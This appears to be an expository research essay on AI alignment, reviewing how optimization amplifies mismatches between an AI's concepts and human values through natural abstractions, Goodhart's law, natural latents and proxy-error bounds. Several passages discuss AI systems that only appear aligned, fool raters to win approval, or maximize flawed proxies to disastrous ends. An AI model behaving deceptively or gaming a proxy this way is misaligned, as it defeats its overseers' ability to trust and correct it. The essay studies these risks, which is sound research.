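# How strong optimization can magnify small differences between an AI's concepts and human ones

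## Background: learned concepts, human concepts and strong optimization

AI systems learn concepts from examples, and a learned concept can match the human one on every example but differ from it elsewhere. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about how much such differences matter once a powerful system acts on the concept. Some expect even a small difference to ruin the outcome, because a system that searches hard for the best-scoring result will find cases where its concept is wrong. Others think many differences stay harmless however hard the system searches.

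In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a neural network trained to classify photographs to generate images of objects. They started with random noise and changed it step by step to raise the network's score for a given object, while keeping the image's statistics close to those of natural images. For "dumbbell", they got dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. They guessed that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, "dumbbell" and "dumbbell plus arm" gave the same answer on every training photograph, and the difference showed only when they optimized an image for the highest score.

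In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how a gap between a learned concept and the human one could cause harm in a very powerful system. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that a training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fits a concept of "smile" that includes tiny molecular smiley faces as well as it fits one that excludes them. A superintelligent system with the wider concept could fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard replied that a recognizer better than any human at reading expressions would not make so crude a mistake. Perhaps it would not, but a system could become that good at reading ordinary human faces without learning whether a molecule-sized face should count, because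 ordinary photographs don't settle that question.

### Abstractions and the natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction, or concept, is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. "Tree" is an abstraction of a particular arrangement of atoms. Someone who knows only that a tree stands at the end of the road can predict that it will still be there tomorrow, that it gives shade and that it would burn. The summary omits details that hardly anyone needs, such as the position of every cell in the bark.

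The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different learners, including humans and AIs, come to use roughly the same abstractions. If the hypothesis is right, an AI that learned to predict what happens in forests would end up with something close to the human concept "tree", even if nobody taught it the word. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the claim into three parts: most physical systems have short summaries that contain all the information about them that is relevant far away; these summaries are the concepts people use in daily life; and a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same ones.

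The main reason to believe this is that most details have no effect far from where they occur. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The cat's position and direction affect the mouse, but the movement of each hair is lost in noise before it can have any effect. The same few quantities would be useful to other creatures, and to machines, that had to deal with the cat.

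Under the hypothesis, concepts form a nearly discrete set. For example, learners track a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature, but not an arbitrary mixture of the two. Chan and colleagues still expect a little ambiguity, since slightly different versions of a concept suit learners with different values and surroundings. So even if the hypothesis is true, an AI's concepts would only approximately match human ones, and it would remain an open question how strong optimization affects the remaining differences.

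Evidence from neural networks is mixed. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge towards a common internal model of reality as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates the usual similarity scores, because wide or deep networks can look alike by chance. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairs of inputs. The convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the correction itself can cause this disappearance, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the best match over all pairs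 of layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, similarity in overall structure still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether networks converge in overall structure.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks can agree on one distribution of inputs and differ elsewhere. A finding that networks converge therefore holds only for the kind of input that the researchers compared, and an optimizer may reach inputs that are very different.

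### Plans that aim an AI at human values

A value-targeting plan is a plan to make an AI safe by having it pursue human values as represented in its own concepts. Designers would find the AI's learned concept of what people value and make that its goal, so they would not have to write human values down. The plan can work only if the AI has such a concept and the concept is close enough to the human one, which is why supporters hope the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

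How much the hypothesis could help such a plan depends on which human concepts are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the quantum states that make them up, so a goal that captures what people care about needs those concepts as inputs, and shared abstractions would supply them. A stronger claim is that "what people value" is itself a natural abstraction. Chan and colleagues describe a world where this is true as especially fortunate, one in which even very simple schemes might succeed, and Wentworth's argument for alignment by default depends on something like it. In a less fortunate world, the AI would share the human concepts of friendship and music but have no simple concept of how people weigh one against the other. Researchers could still read many of its thoughts more easily, but they would have no ready-made goal to give it.

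### Measuring the mismatch and the pressure

The true value function, usually written u, scores outcomes as the humans concerned would score them. The proxy, written u′, is the function the optimizer maximizes instead. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, retells a story about a Soviet nail factory that shows the difference. Planners wanted useful nails (u) but rewarded the number of nails (u′), so the factory made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, the factory made nails that were more like lumps of steel.

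Optimization pressure is how far a process moves outcomes towards high scores on its target, compared with what would have happened without the process. Choosing the best of a billion plans applies far more pressure than choosing the better of two.

A proxy's uniform error is the largest gap between the proxy and the true value over all reachable outcomes, while its average error is the gap averaged over some familiar distribution of outcomes. Suppose an AI can bring about a million different outcomes, which people would score from 0 to 100. The proxy matches people's scores on all of them except one, which people would score 0 and the proxy scores 1,000. If all outcomes are equally common, the average error is 0.001, while the uniform error is 1,000. Someone who checked a few thousand outcomes at random would almost certainly find no errors, but an AI that maximized the proxy would pick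 the worthless outcome every time.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a distribution P after optimization and Q before it, the formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. Turning a fair coin into one that always lands heads takes 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats. In the example above, going from an even chance over the million outcomes to certainty of the worthless one takes about 20 bits. Researchers often use KL divergence as a stand-in for optimization pressure. It is a crude one, since a shift towards high scores counts no more than an equally large shift in some other direction.

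Those 20 bits raise the average error from 0.001 to 1,000. An average error that is small on the familiar distribution may grow once outcomes fall outside it. If the error is uniformly small, it stays small whatever outcome the optimizer selects, which limits the loss from maximizing the proxy. Unfortunately, tests on samples mostly give information about the average error.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true value once the proxy becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

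In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise, so the selected option's true value tends to fall short of its proxy value.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between proxy and value no longer holds. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit, its readings track storm damage well on ordinary days but poorly in a hurricane.

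Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal it is meant to track. For example, a teacher who inflates students' grades raises the measure of learning without helping them learn more.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

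These mechanisms do very different amounts of damage. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the regressional kind is unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal in the tail. The divergence may still be mild. *Goodhart's Curse*, an undated article on the forum LessWrong, considers two positively correlated, normally distributed quantities, only one of which can be observed. Choosing the highest observed value is still the best way to get a high value of the hidden quantity, and the result is usually very high. The molecular smileys look much more like the extremal kind, because the search has left the region where smiles go with happiness.

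Some proxies also remain reliable under any amount of optimization pressure. Wentworth imagines engineers who want a device to leak no secrets by radio. If they design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, a clever eavesdropper can still extract information from subtler statistics. If they ensure zero mutual information, the leaked signal carries no information about the internal ones, so the eavesdropper learns nothing however hard he tries. A commenter objected that nobody can confirm exactly zero mutual information from finite samples. Wentworth answered that approximation is harmless as long as it holds everywhere, and that engineers can design for a property they could not measure in an arbitrary system. That seems right for a circuit, but it is less reassuring for a neural network, whose concepts come from training rather than an engineer's design.

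### The claim that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for needing a close match. He claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He accepted that a good future could be strange and full of beings unlike us, but argued that it would still have to come from values like ours, and that most other goals lead to dull futures.

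Yudkowsky's main example is a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. He did not expect an AI to acquire boredom just by being intelligent, since an efficient maximizer explores only as long as exploring is worthwhile and then repeats the best option it has found. He considers the human taste for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution. In a companion example, the mind lacks the requirement that feelings refer to something real, so it spends eternity feeling that it has made discoveries without making any.

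These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky said that the full defence would take up most of his earlier writing. He also allowed that not every omission would destroy all value, and claimed only that more than one would. In the boredom case, the size of the omission depends on how it is measured. It is small as a count of items missing from a list of human values, but enormous as uniform error, because the incomplete list gives its top score to a future that people would rate close to worthless. The example is therefore good evidence that a short omission in the description of a value function can be a large error in the function, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the function is slightly wrong everywhere.

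### Whether concepts differ, and whether it matters

Arguments on this topic often conflate the question of whether an AI's concept differs from the human one with the question of whether optimization makes the difference matter. The natural abstraction hypothesis bears mainly on the first question, and Goodhart's law on the second.

Suppose an AI agrees with people about every oak and pine, but its concept of "tree" also includes certain tall shrubs. If a forester uses it to label a survey, it mislabels a few plants. If someone tells it to fit as many trees as possible on a hectare, and the shrubs need less room than real trees, it plants only shrubs. This mismatch is exploitable, meaning that maximizing the proxy, here the AI's count of trees, leads to outcomes of much lower true value. If the shrubs need more room than pines, the same AI with the same wrong concept plants pines. The mismatch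 is then benign, meaning that it does little harm even under full optimization pressure, because the highest-scoring choice is a real tree.

Optimizing a concept that exactly matches the human one can still go wrong if that concept is the wrong target. Yudkowsky added that an AI whose concept of a smile matched Hibbard's for every possible facial expression would still, once powerful enough, fix human faces into permanent smiles. It would be maximizing smiling, when people wanted happiness. The important comparison is therefore between the proxy and the true value function.

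Evidence about how similar an AI's concepts are to human ones is therefore not enough to show whether a value-targeting plan is safe or will fail. We also need to know what kind of mismatch is present, what happens to it as optimization pressure rises, and how much true value people lose as a result. Does aiming an AI at human values require a nearly exact match, or only the absence of certain kinds of error?

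## Pointing an AI at its own learned concept of human values

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how ordinary machine learning might produce an AI that pursues human values, without any breakthrough in alignment research. Wentworth gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working. His argument is still a useful first case because it explains how an AI's concept of human values could come to match the human one almost exactly.

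### How a predictive system might learn values

Wentworth starts with an extreme case, a computer simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation predicts everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains all there is to know about those values. But nobody could make the values an optimizer's target without first specifying which pattern of molecules they are. In the same way, a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but has no variable for "tree". On this view, locating the values inside a model is harder than getting the information into it.

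Neural networks seem to do better than the simulation. Researchers have found that in some networks trained only to predict, a single neuron or a simple combination of a few neurons responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because a network has too little capacity to track every molecule, so it has to rely on natural abstractions such as "tree". He argued that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. The concept of a human holds a lot of information that divides approximately into components, one of which is values.

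Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. One objection is that human values are a jumble of evolutionary accidents, as Yudkowsky had stressed. Wentworth replied that trees are a jumble too, yet a simple concept covers them.

The concept "tree" is simple because it leaves out nearly all the detail of actual trees, which a forester can do without. Someone who wants to maximize human values may need much more of the detail, if Yudkowsky is right that leaving out boredom alone would ruin the future. A simple concept of human values may well exist, but it could be simple because it omits things that matter.

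### Turning the concept into a goal

A system that can represent human values doesn't necessarily pursue them. To give it that goal, developers would train it further on data about what people want. Wentworth holds that any such data is at best a proxy for what people value. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he joked that he suspects people who name kale salad as their favourite food of trying to impress. A system that learned to match such answers perfectly would learn what people say, including where they are wrong about themselves.

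He hopes that training will take a shortcut. If the system already has a simple representation of human values, it can score well on the new data by using that representation, without having to model how the developers collected the data.

Human language learning suggests that such shortcuts are possible. In the interview, Wentworth roughly estimated that a learner considering every possible way of sorting one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple" would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of things a word is likely to mean. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* gave a similar example. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets in turn, you assume they mean power outlets, not places you shouldn't touch with a screwdriver.

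The shortcut works only if the data is neither too poor nor too good. Suppose developers train a system on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters tend to approve of confident answers even when these are wrong. A handful of ratings doesn't show whether the developers want valuable answers, polite ones or short ones. With millions of ratings, the system can learn that confident mistakes score well, and then a model of the raters predicts the data better than a model of human values does. In between, the data may be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal the raters' habits. Wentworth acknowledged that this middle range might not exist.

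It probably also gets narrower as systems improve, because a more capable system can learn the raters' habits from fewer ratings. Collecting more feedback, the natural response to a system that misunderstands people, could make this problem worse.

Wentworth expected most training objectives to miss the window, because they differ so much from human values that even a little data shows the difference. Developers might still reach a good objective by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want, but this selects for systems that seem to do it, whether or not they do. He considered deception the most likely failure, and used the word for any system optimized to look as if it is working, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

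He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the AI has a simple representation of human values. Multiplying this by the 70% chance of such a representation gives 7–14%, which he rounded to about 10% in the short term. He guessed half that for the long term, and all these numbers are one person's judgment. He was fairly optimistic that an AI would know what people value, but much less optimistic that training would make it care about those values.

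### Neighbouring concepts

A system good enough to predict people would also have concepts very close to human values. One commenter on the post pointed out that such a system would represent what people say about their values, probably with a separate version for each of several groups. If the training data consists of what people say, these concepts fit the data better than the values do. The more such concepts the system has, the more likely one of them is to be the best match.

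The reviewer who discussed power outlets raised a related problem with the phrase "human values." It could mean whatever an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, but nobody today could recognize examples of that. It could also mean what people ordinarily use the phrase for, which an AI could easily learn from text. But ordinary usage is full of contradictions, and the reviewer expected an AI that maximized it to produce displays of virtue and little real improvement. He thought the 10% estimate was much too high.

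The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't remove this difficulty. If concepts form a nearly discrete set, the system won't end up with an arbitrary blend of values and approval, but it can still end up with approval. That is much worse than a slightly inaccurate concept of values, because approval is a different concept that happens to agree with values on the training data. Strong optimization would probably make the two diverge, since persuading or fooling people is often an easier way to get their approval than helping them.

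### Values and the things people value

In the discussion that followed, Wentworth said he was fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are, because values differ between cultures far more than the concept "tree" does. He said almost everyone he talked to about the post had missed this distinction.

This weakens the plan considerably. Training may have to build a concept of value from natural concepts and learn from the data how much each one matters, in which case it would also pick up the data's flaws.

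In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that good abstractions would hugely reduce the number of value functions to consider. He also argued that the plan needs only the weaker condition that values are short to describe for a system that already has many natural abstractions. Another reviewer thought this argument could be made rigorous. If the right answer has a short description in terms of what the system already knows, the system needs fewer labelled examples to find it. But it still needs some, and those examples can misrepresent human values in the usual ways.

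A short description of human values isn't necessarily accurate. If the system can describe human values briefly, it can probably describe a version that leaves out boredom just as briefly.

### Rough approximations and successor systems

Training that rewards one goal can produce a system that pursues a slightly different one, and strong optimization might then amplify the difference. When a commenter raised this problem, Wentworth replied that such a mismatch is much less likely if the intended goal is a natural abstraction, because many different predictive systems would learn a basically correct version of it. Training would then be unlikely to settle on a rough approximation, especially if it started from a system that already had the correct version.

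Another commenter answered that this helps with only one kind of failure. A system might have an accurate concept of human values in its model of the world but pursue something else, and use the concept to appear well behaved. That seems right, since Wentworth's reply gives reason to think the correct concept is more likely to be available, but little reason to think the system's goal will refer to it.

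A third commenter doubted that the concepts would match so well. He predicted that two image networks trained on different data would often disagree about borderline cases, such as logs, saplings and plastic Christmas trees. An AI told to maximize the number of trees might then build a factory for plastic ones.

Wentworth himself worried that errors would grow over a longer period. His plan would align one AI of at least roughly human ability, which would work out how to align its successors. He thought it plausible that each system would pass on a worse version of its flaws. For example, a system that tries to look helpful would design a successor even better at looking helpful. He therefore considered an AI with a basically correct model of human values much safer than one that merely avoids immediate disaster.

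If each AI passes 1.5 times its own error to the next, an error of 1% grows to about 58% after ten generations. If each one halves the error instead, it shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size. Some commenters hoped for something like the second case, because people want AI systems to keep improving their understanding of human values. A system that had learned this preference correctly would try to fix its other errors. This requires the system to have no error in what it learned about fixing errors.

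Nobody knows which case is more realistic, and Wentworth acknowledged that people would have no sure way to tell whether his path had worked. They would be trusting an AI to align its successors without knowing that it was aligned itself.

### Natural latents

All of this assumes that an AI and a human can have "the same" concept. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have proposed a mathematical account of what that means. It uses latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when someone can be certain that a latent variable in their own model corresponds to something in another agent's model.

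Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part is enough to work out Λ without the other, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of the gas meets both conditions, at least approximately. Either chunk is enough to estimate it, and given the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one chunk provides no further information about the other. The bias of a coin is not a natural latent over three single flips because, although the flips are independent given the bias, one flip is not enough to work out the bias.

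The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Their latent variables may be completely different, as long as each satisfies mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Bob's latent mediates between the two parts, so it must carry all the information they share. Alice can recover her latent from either part, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because conditioning on either one makes the two parts independent. Bob's latent must determine Alice's in both cases, so she must be able to compute hers from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they are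 the same up to relabelling.

Alice could be a human and Bob an AI. If the human's concept is a natural latent, and the AI's model explains everything the two parts have in common, then the human's concept is somewhere in the AI's model, even if the AI's design is completely unfamiliar. This would help a value-targeting plan. It would also help other plans, because a system can do little with an instruction if it has no concept corresponding to the words.

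However, the theorem doesn't establish that any particular human concept is a natural latent, and some parts of the world have no natural latent. Human values look like a hard case. If the parts are two groups of people, redundancy requires that either group alone be enough to work out the values. Only values the groups share could pass this test, and those might leave out much of what each group cares about.

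### How the theorem measures error

Real concepts rarely meet the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. They measure the failure of mediation by the KL divergence between the actual distribution and one in which the parts really are independent given the latent:

ε_med = D( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) ).

For redundancy they use conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after someone has seen one part:

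H(Λ | X₁) = −Σ P(x₁, λ) log P(λ | x₁).

If this is at most ε_red for each part, then Alice's average uncertainty about her own latent, once she knows Bob's, is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, she considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The two batches usually have the same majority, and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

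Nearly all of the 0.058 bits comes from coins that are almost fair. If a coin's bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5, the majority is close to a toss-up, so its uncertainty is about 1 bit. Only about 6% of the possible coins are this close to fair.

An optimizer can change those proportions. Suppose it selects a group of outcomes that originally had probability 2^−k, which takes k bits of optimization pressure as measured by KL divergence. If the average error was ε before, it can be as high as 2^k × ε within the selected group, because all of the error may have been concentrated there. With Carol's 0.12 bits, 3 bits of pressure raise the limit to 0.96 bits. Uncertainty about the majority can never exceed 1 bit, because it is a yes-or-no question, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing once an optimizer picks one coin in eight.

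Optimization may not increase the error. The error will shrink if the optimizer picks coins with a bias above 0.9, because the two batches will then agree almost every time. But if it picks nearly fair coins, the batches will disagree about half the time. The average error before optimization is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

Another limitation is that Alice and Bob must make identical predictions about the two parts. An AI that predicts the world much better than people do won't meet this condition exactly. Wentworth and Lorell have acknowledged that the theorem is not robust when the predictions agree only approximately, though they have a partial workaround.

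The choice of error measure has also caused trouble in related work. In their forum introduction to *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that an earlier paper of theirs used stochastic natural latents. For these, each part has to give as much information about the latent as both parts together, but it needn't settle the latent's value. They switched to the stricter version after they thought they had proved that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one does too. In October 2025, two other researchers found that a result behind this proof was wrong. Lorell soon proved a replacement using a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. KL divergence averages over only one of them, so it gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under that one but common under the other. The translation theorem has its own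 proof, which doesn't depend on the faulty result.

### An illustration with 1,000 flips

Selecting among coins is a mild form of optimization. A stronger optimizer could interfere with the flips themselves, as the following made-up illustration shows.

A coin lands heads 60% of the time. The human concept is the share of heads in 1,000 flips, and the AI's concept is the share in the first 500. Both are usually near 0.6, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.015. Someone who compared them on many ordinary series of flips would conclude that the AI's concept was a very good approximation of the human one.

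Now an optimizer maximizes the AI's concept by turning every coin in the first 500 to heads, which raises its value to 1.0. The other 500 flips still contain about 300 heads, so the value of the human concept is about 0.8. The gap has grown to about 0.2, roughly 13 times its usual size. By chance, 500 heads in a row would come up about once in 10^111 tries, so no amount of ordinary testing would have included this case.

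How much people lose depends on how many tails the optimizer could have turned. It had to turn about 200 to get there. If it could turn only 200, the mismatch is benign and people lost nothing, because turning any other 200 tails would also have given a share of 0.8. If it could have turned all 400, people missed out on another 0.2.

The loss is worse if adding heads to one half removes them from the other. Suppose each extra head in the first half removes one from the second. The score on the AI's concept still rises to 1.0, but the score on the human concept stays at 0.6. If each extra head removes one and a half, the second half ends up with no heads and the score on the human concept falls to 0.5. The mismatch is now exploitable, even though the AI's concept hasn't changed.

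A supporter of value-targeting plans can reply that this optimizer had the wrong target. The natural latent here is the coin's bias, and the share of heads in the first 500 flips is only a measurement of it. An optimizer aimed at the bias would change the coin, for example by weighting one side. If it raised the bias to 0.9, the share of heads in each half of the next series of flips would rise to about 0.9. The two shares would stay as close as before, because the bias affects both halves in the same way.

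This is a good reply because the first optimizer, like the teacher who inflates grades, raised a measurement without improving what it measures. The reply also fits Wentworth's later view that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. A small error in estimating the bias does little harm if the optimizer really acts on the bias.

But training has to give the AI that target, and on ordinary flips the bias and the first 500 results are almost impossible to tell apart. Wentworth's window has the same problem, with human values in place of the bias and the ratings in place of the first 500 flips. The more precisely the AI fits the data, the more likely it is to aim at the ratings.

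The coin is also unusually simple, since a single number governs every flip. Human values probably can't be reduced to one number. If many separate things make an outcome good, an optimizer could increase some and neglect others, and the human and AI readings could diverge even though neither is merely a measurement.

### Finite distances and usable translations

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their review of the theory in 2023, before the translation theorem took its present form, but some of their criticisms are still relevant to how exact a match the theorem can provide.

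Chan and colleagues objected that the theorems of the time concerned infinite limits, while most concepts people care about apply at moderate distances. The best known of these theorems is Wentworth's telephone theorem. In the AXRP interview, he summarized it as the claim that only information preserved almost perfectly along the way stays relevant over a long distance. But the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, even though in another galaxy it is as irrelevant as the position of a single atom. A theorem about infinite distances is therefore little help in understanding concepts about gears, and presumably even less help with friendship. Wentworth agreed, and later said that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

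The 2025 theorem answers much of this. It applies to two finite parts of the world and gives a definite bound on the average error, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell note that treating each roll as a separate part gives a poor result, because the bound grows with the number of parts. They get a much better result by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

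The choice of parts can matter even more. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point, so each particle's position gives information about the other's. But a physicist could instead describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and this shared information can then disappear. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into local patches. Chan and colleagues were not convinced, since the centre of mass is a reasonable quantity to use. The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the parts.

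Their most serious criticism for a value-targeting plan is that shared information may be impossible to use. Cryptographers work with functions believed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose an AI stores a human concept scrambled by such a function. The stored version fully determines the original, so the conditional entropy is zero and the translation counts as perfect, but nobody could carry it out because unscrambling would take far too long. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said in 2023 that the representation of abstractions had become his main focus.

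A neural network is unlikely to encrypt its concepts, and the simple tree neurons suggest that many concepts are easy to read. But Wentworth's plan needs a representation of human values that is simple enough for further training to find, which is a stronger requirement than having the information somewhere in the network. If the exact concept is too hard to find, training will probably produce an easier one that gives similar answers on the training data. The translation theorem doesn't limit how badly that substitute could do under strong optimization.

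## A value function slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in a few places

If a proxy is close to the true value function at every outcome an AI can reach, maximizing it does little harm, however powerful the AI is. But if the proxy is close on average and far off at a few outcomes, maximizing it can lead to the worst possible outcome. Both claims have short proofs.

### The 2ε bound

Suppose the proxy u′ is within ε of the true value u at every reachable outcome, so its uniform error is at most ε. Let x* be the outcome with the highest true value and x′ the outcome with the highest proxy value. Then

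u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no outcome has a higher proxy value than x′. An AI that maximizes the proxy therefore picks an outcome at most 2ε worse for people than the best one available. If people score outcomes from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never off by more than 1 point, the AI's choice scores at most 2 points below the best. The gap can be the full 2 points if the proxy gives 89 both to the best outcome, which people score at 90, and to another they score at 88, because the AI may then pick the worse one.

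The bound doesn't depend on the strength of the search, so it is the same for an AI that chooses among a trillion plans as for one that chooses among ten. It is often larger than the actual loss. A proxy that is 30 points too high everywhere has a uniform error of 30, but it ranks all outcomes correctly, so maximizing it still picks the best one.

The same argument works for decisions over time. If the proxy's reward is off by at most ε at each step, its total over T steps is off by at most εT, and maximizing the proxy loses at most 2εT, or 2ε per step. This loss can still be large when the things people want are rare. Suppose a robot has 1,000 steps, and people want only a repair, worth 1 point, that takes 600 of them. The proxy is correct except that it gives 0.002 points for each idle step. If the robot does the repair and then idles, it scores 1.8 points. If it idles from the start, it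 scores 2, so it never does the repair. With an error of only 0.002 per step, people lose the 1 point they wanted, and that loss is well under the limit of 4.

### Generalization, not approximation

Wentworth concluded from the bound that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. If people lose 50 points when the AI maximizes the proxy, the proxy must be wrong by at least 25 points at x* or at x′. A large loss therefore requires a large error at some outcome the AI can reach. In real cases, he argued, a proxy works well within some region and is not even roughly right outside it. The Soviet planners' count of nails was a reasonable measure of useful nails as long as the factory made nails of ordinary sizes.

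This seems right, so a value function can be slightly wrong everywhere without ruining the future. But the bound covers only reachable outcomes, and a more capable AI can reach more of them. A proxy might be accurate about everything a present-day system could do but badly wrong about molecular smileys, which only a far more powerful system could build. So ε can increase when an AI gains new abilities, though not when it just searches harder among the same outcomes.

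One commenter doubted that anyone could get a good approximation. For some mathematical quantities, no program can compute even an approximate value, and he suspected that a powerful AI's value function would often be like this. Wentworth's bound helps developers only if they can establish that ε is small.

### One wrong answer in a finite world

Developers can more easily check that a proxy is right nearly all the time than that it is never badly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues at Dovetail Research (2026), studies how much the first guarantee helps when an optimizer of unlimited power maximizes the proxy.

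They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a target function, a starting distribution over states of the world and a number k, its optimizing power, and gives a new distribution. It must meet four conditions:

- At k = 0, the distribution stays as it was.
- Raising k never lowers the expected score on the target.
- As k grows without limit, the chance of a score above any given level short of the maximum approaches 1.
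- As k grows without limit, the expected score approaches the maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent when scores are bounded above and below, as they are in all of the paper's theorems. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability p(x) of each state by e^(k·u′(x)) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. Another puts all the probability on a single best state at once.

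A proxy is catastrophic if maximizing it always reduces the expected true value to the lowest value of any state, regardless of the starting distribution or the optimizer. It is η-catastrophic if the expected true value always ends up at η or below. Both definitions are strict, since a proxy that leads to disaster under only some optimizers doesn't meet them.

In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and all scores lie between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy disagrees with the true value on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose people consider no state perfect (a true value of 1) and don't value all states equally. Then a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|. If β is smaller, the proxy can't disagree on even one state, so it equals the true value function. Otherwise, a proxy can copy the true values everywhere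 except at the worst state, which it scores as 1.

The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and two approaching trains. People give 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 to turning only the second, 0.4 to turning only the first, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. A proxy can match these values in three of the four states, making it 75% accurate, but give the crash a score of 1.0. A strong enough optimizer will then crash the trains, because that state has the highest proxy score.

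The damage can come late. In a variation on this example, suppose that a crash has a one-in-a-million chance at the start and that the other three states are equally likely. The Boltzmann optimizer then gives these results:

| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 150 | 91% | 0.08 |

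Up to k = 50, more optimization improves the results, so an engineer who had tested the system only that far would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

Larger worlds make the test much harder to pass safely. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million states, and training would have to get every one right to exclude every catastrophic proxy.

The result is less bleak if people consider some states perfect. If the true value function takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy then has to disagree with it on every perfect state as well as on the worst one. In a world of 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, that means 101 disagreements, so an error rate of 10%, or 100 states, would be low enough to exclude catastrophe as the paper defines it.

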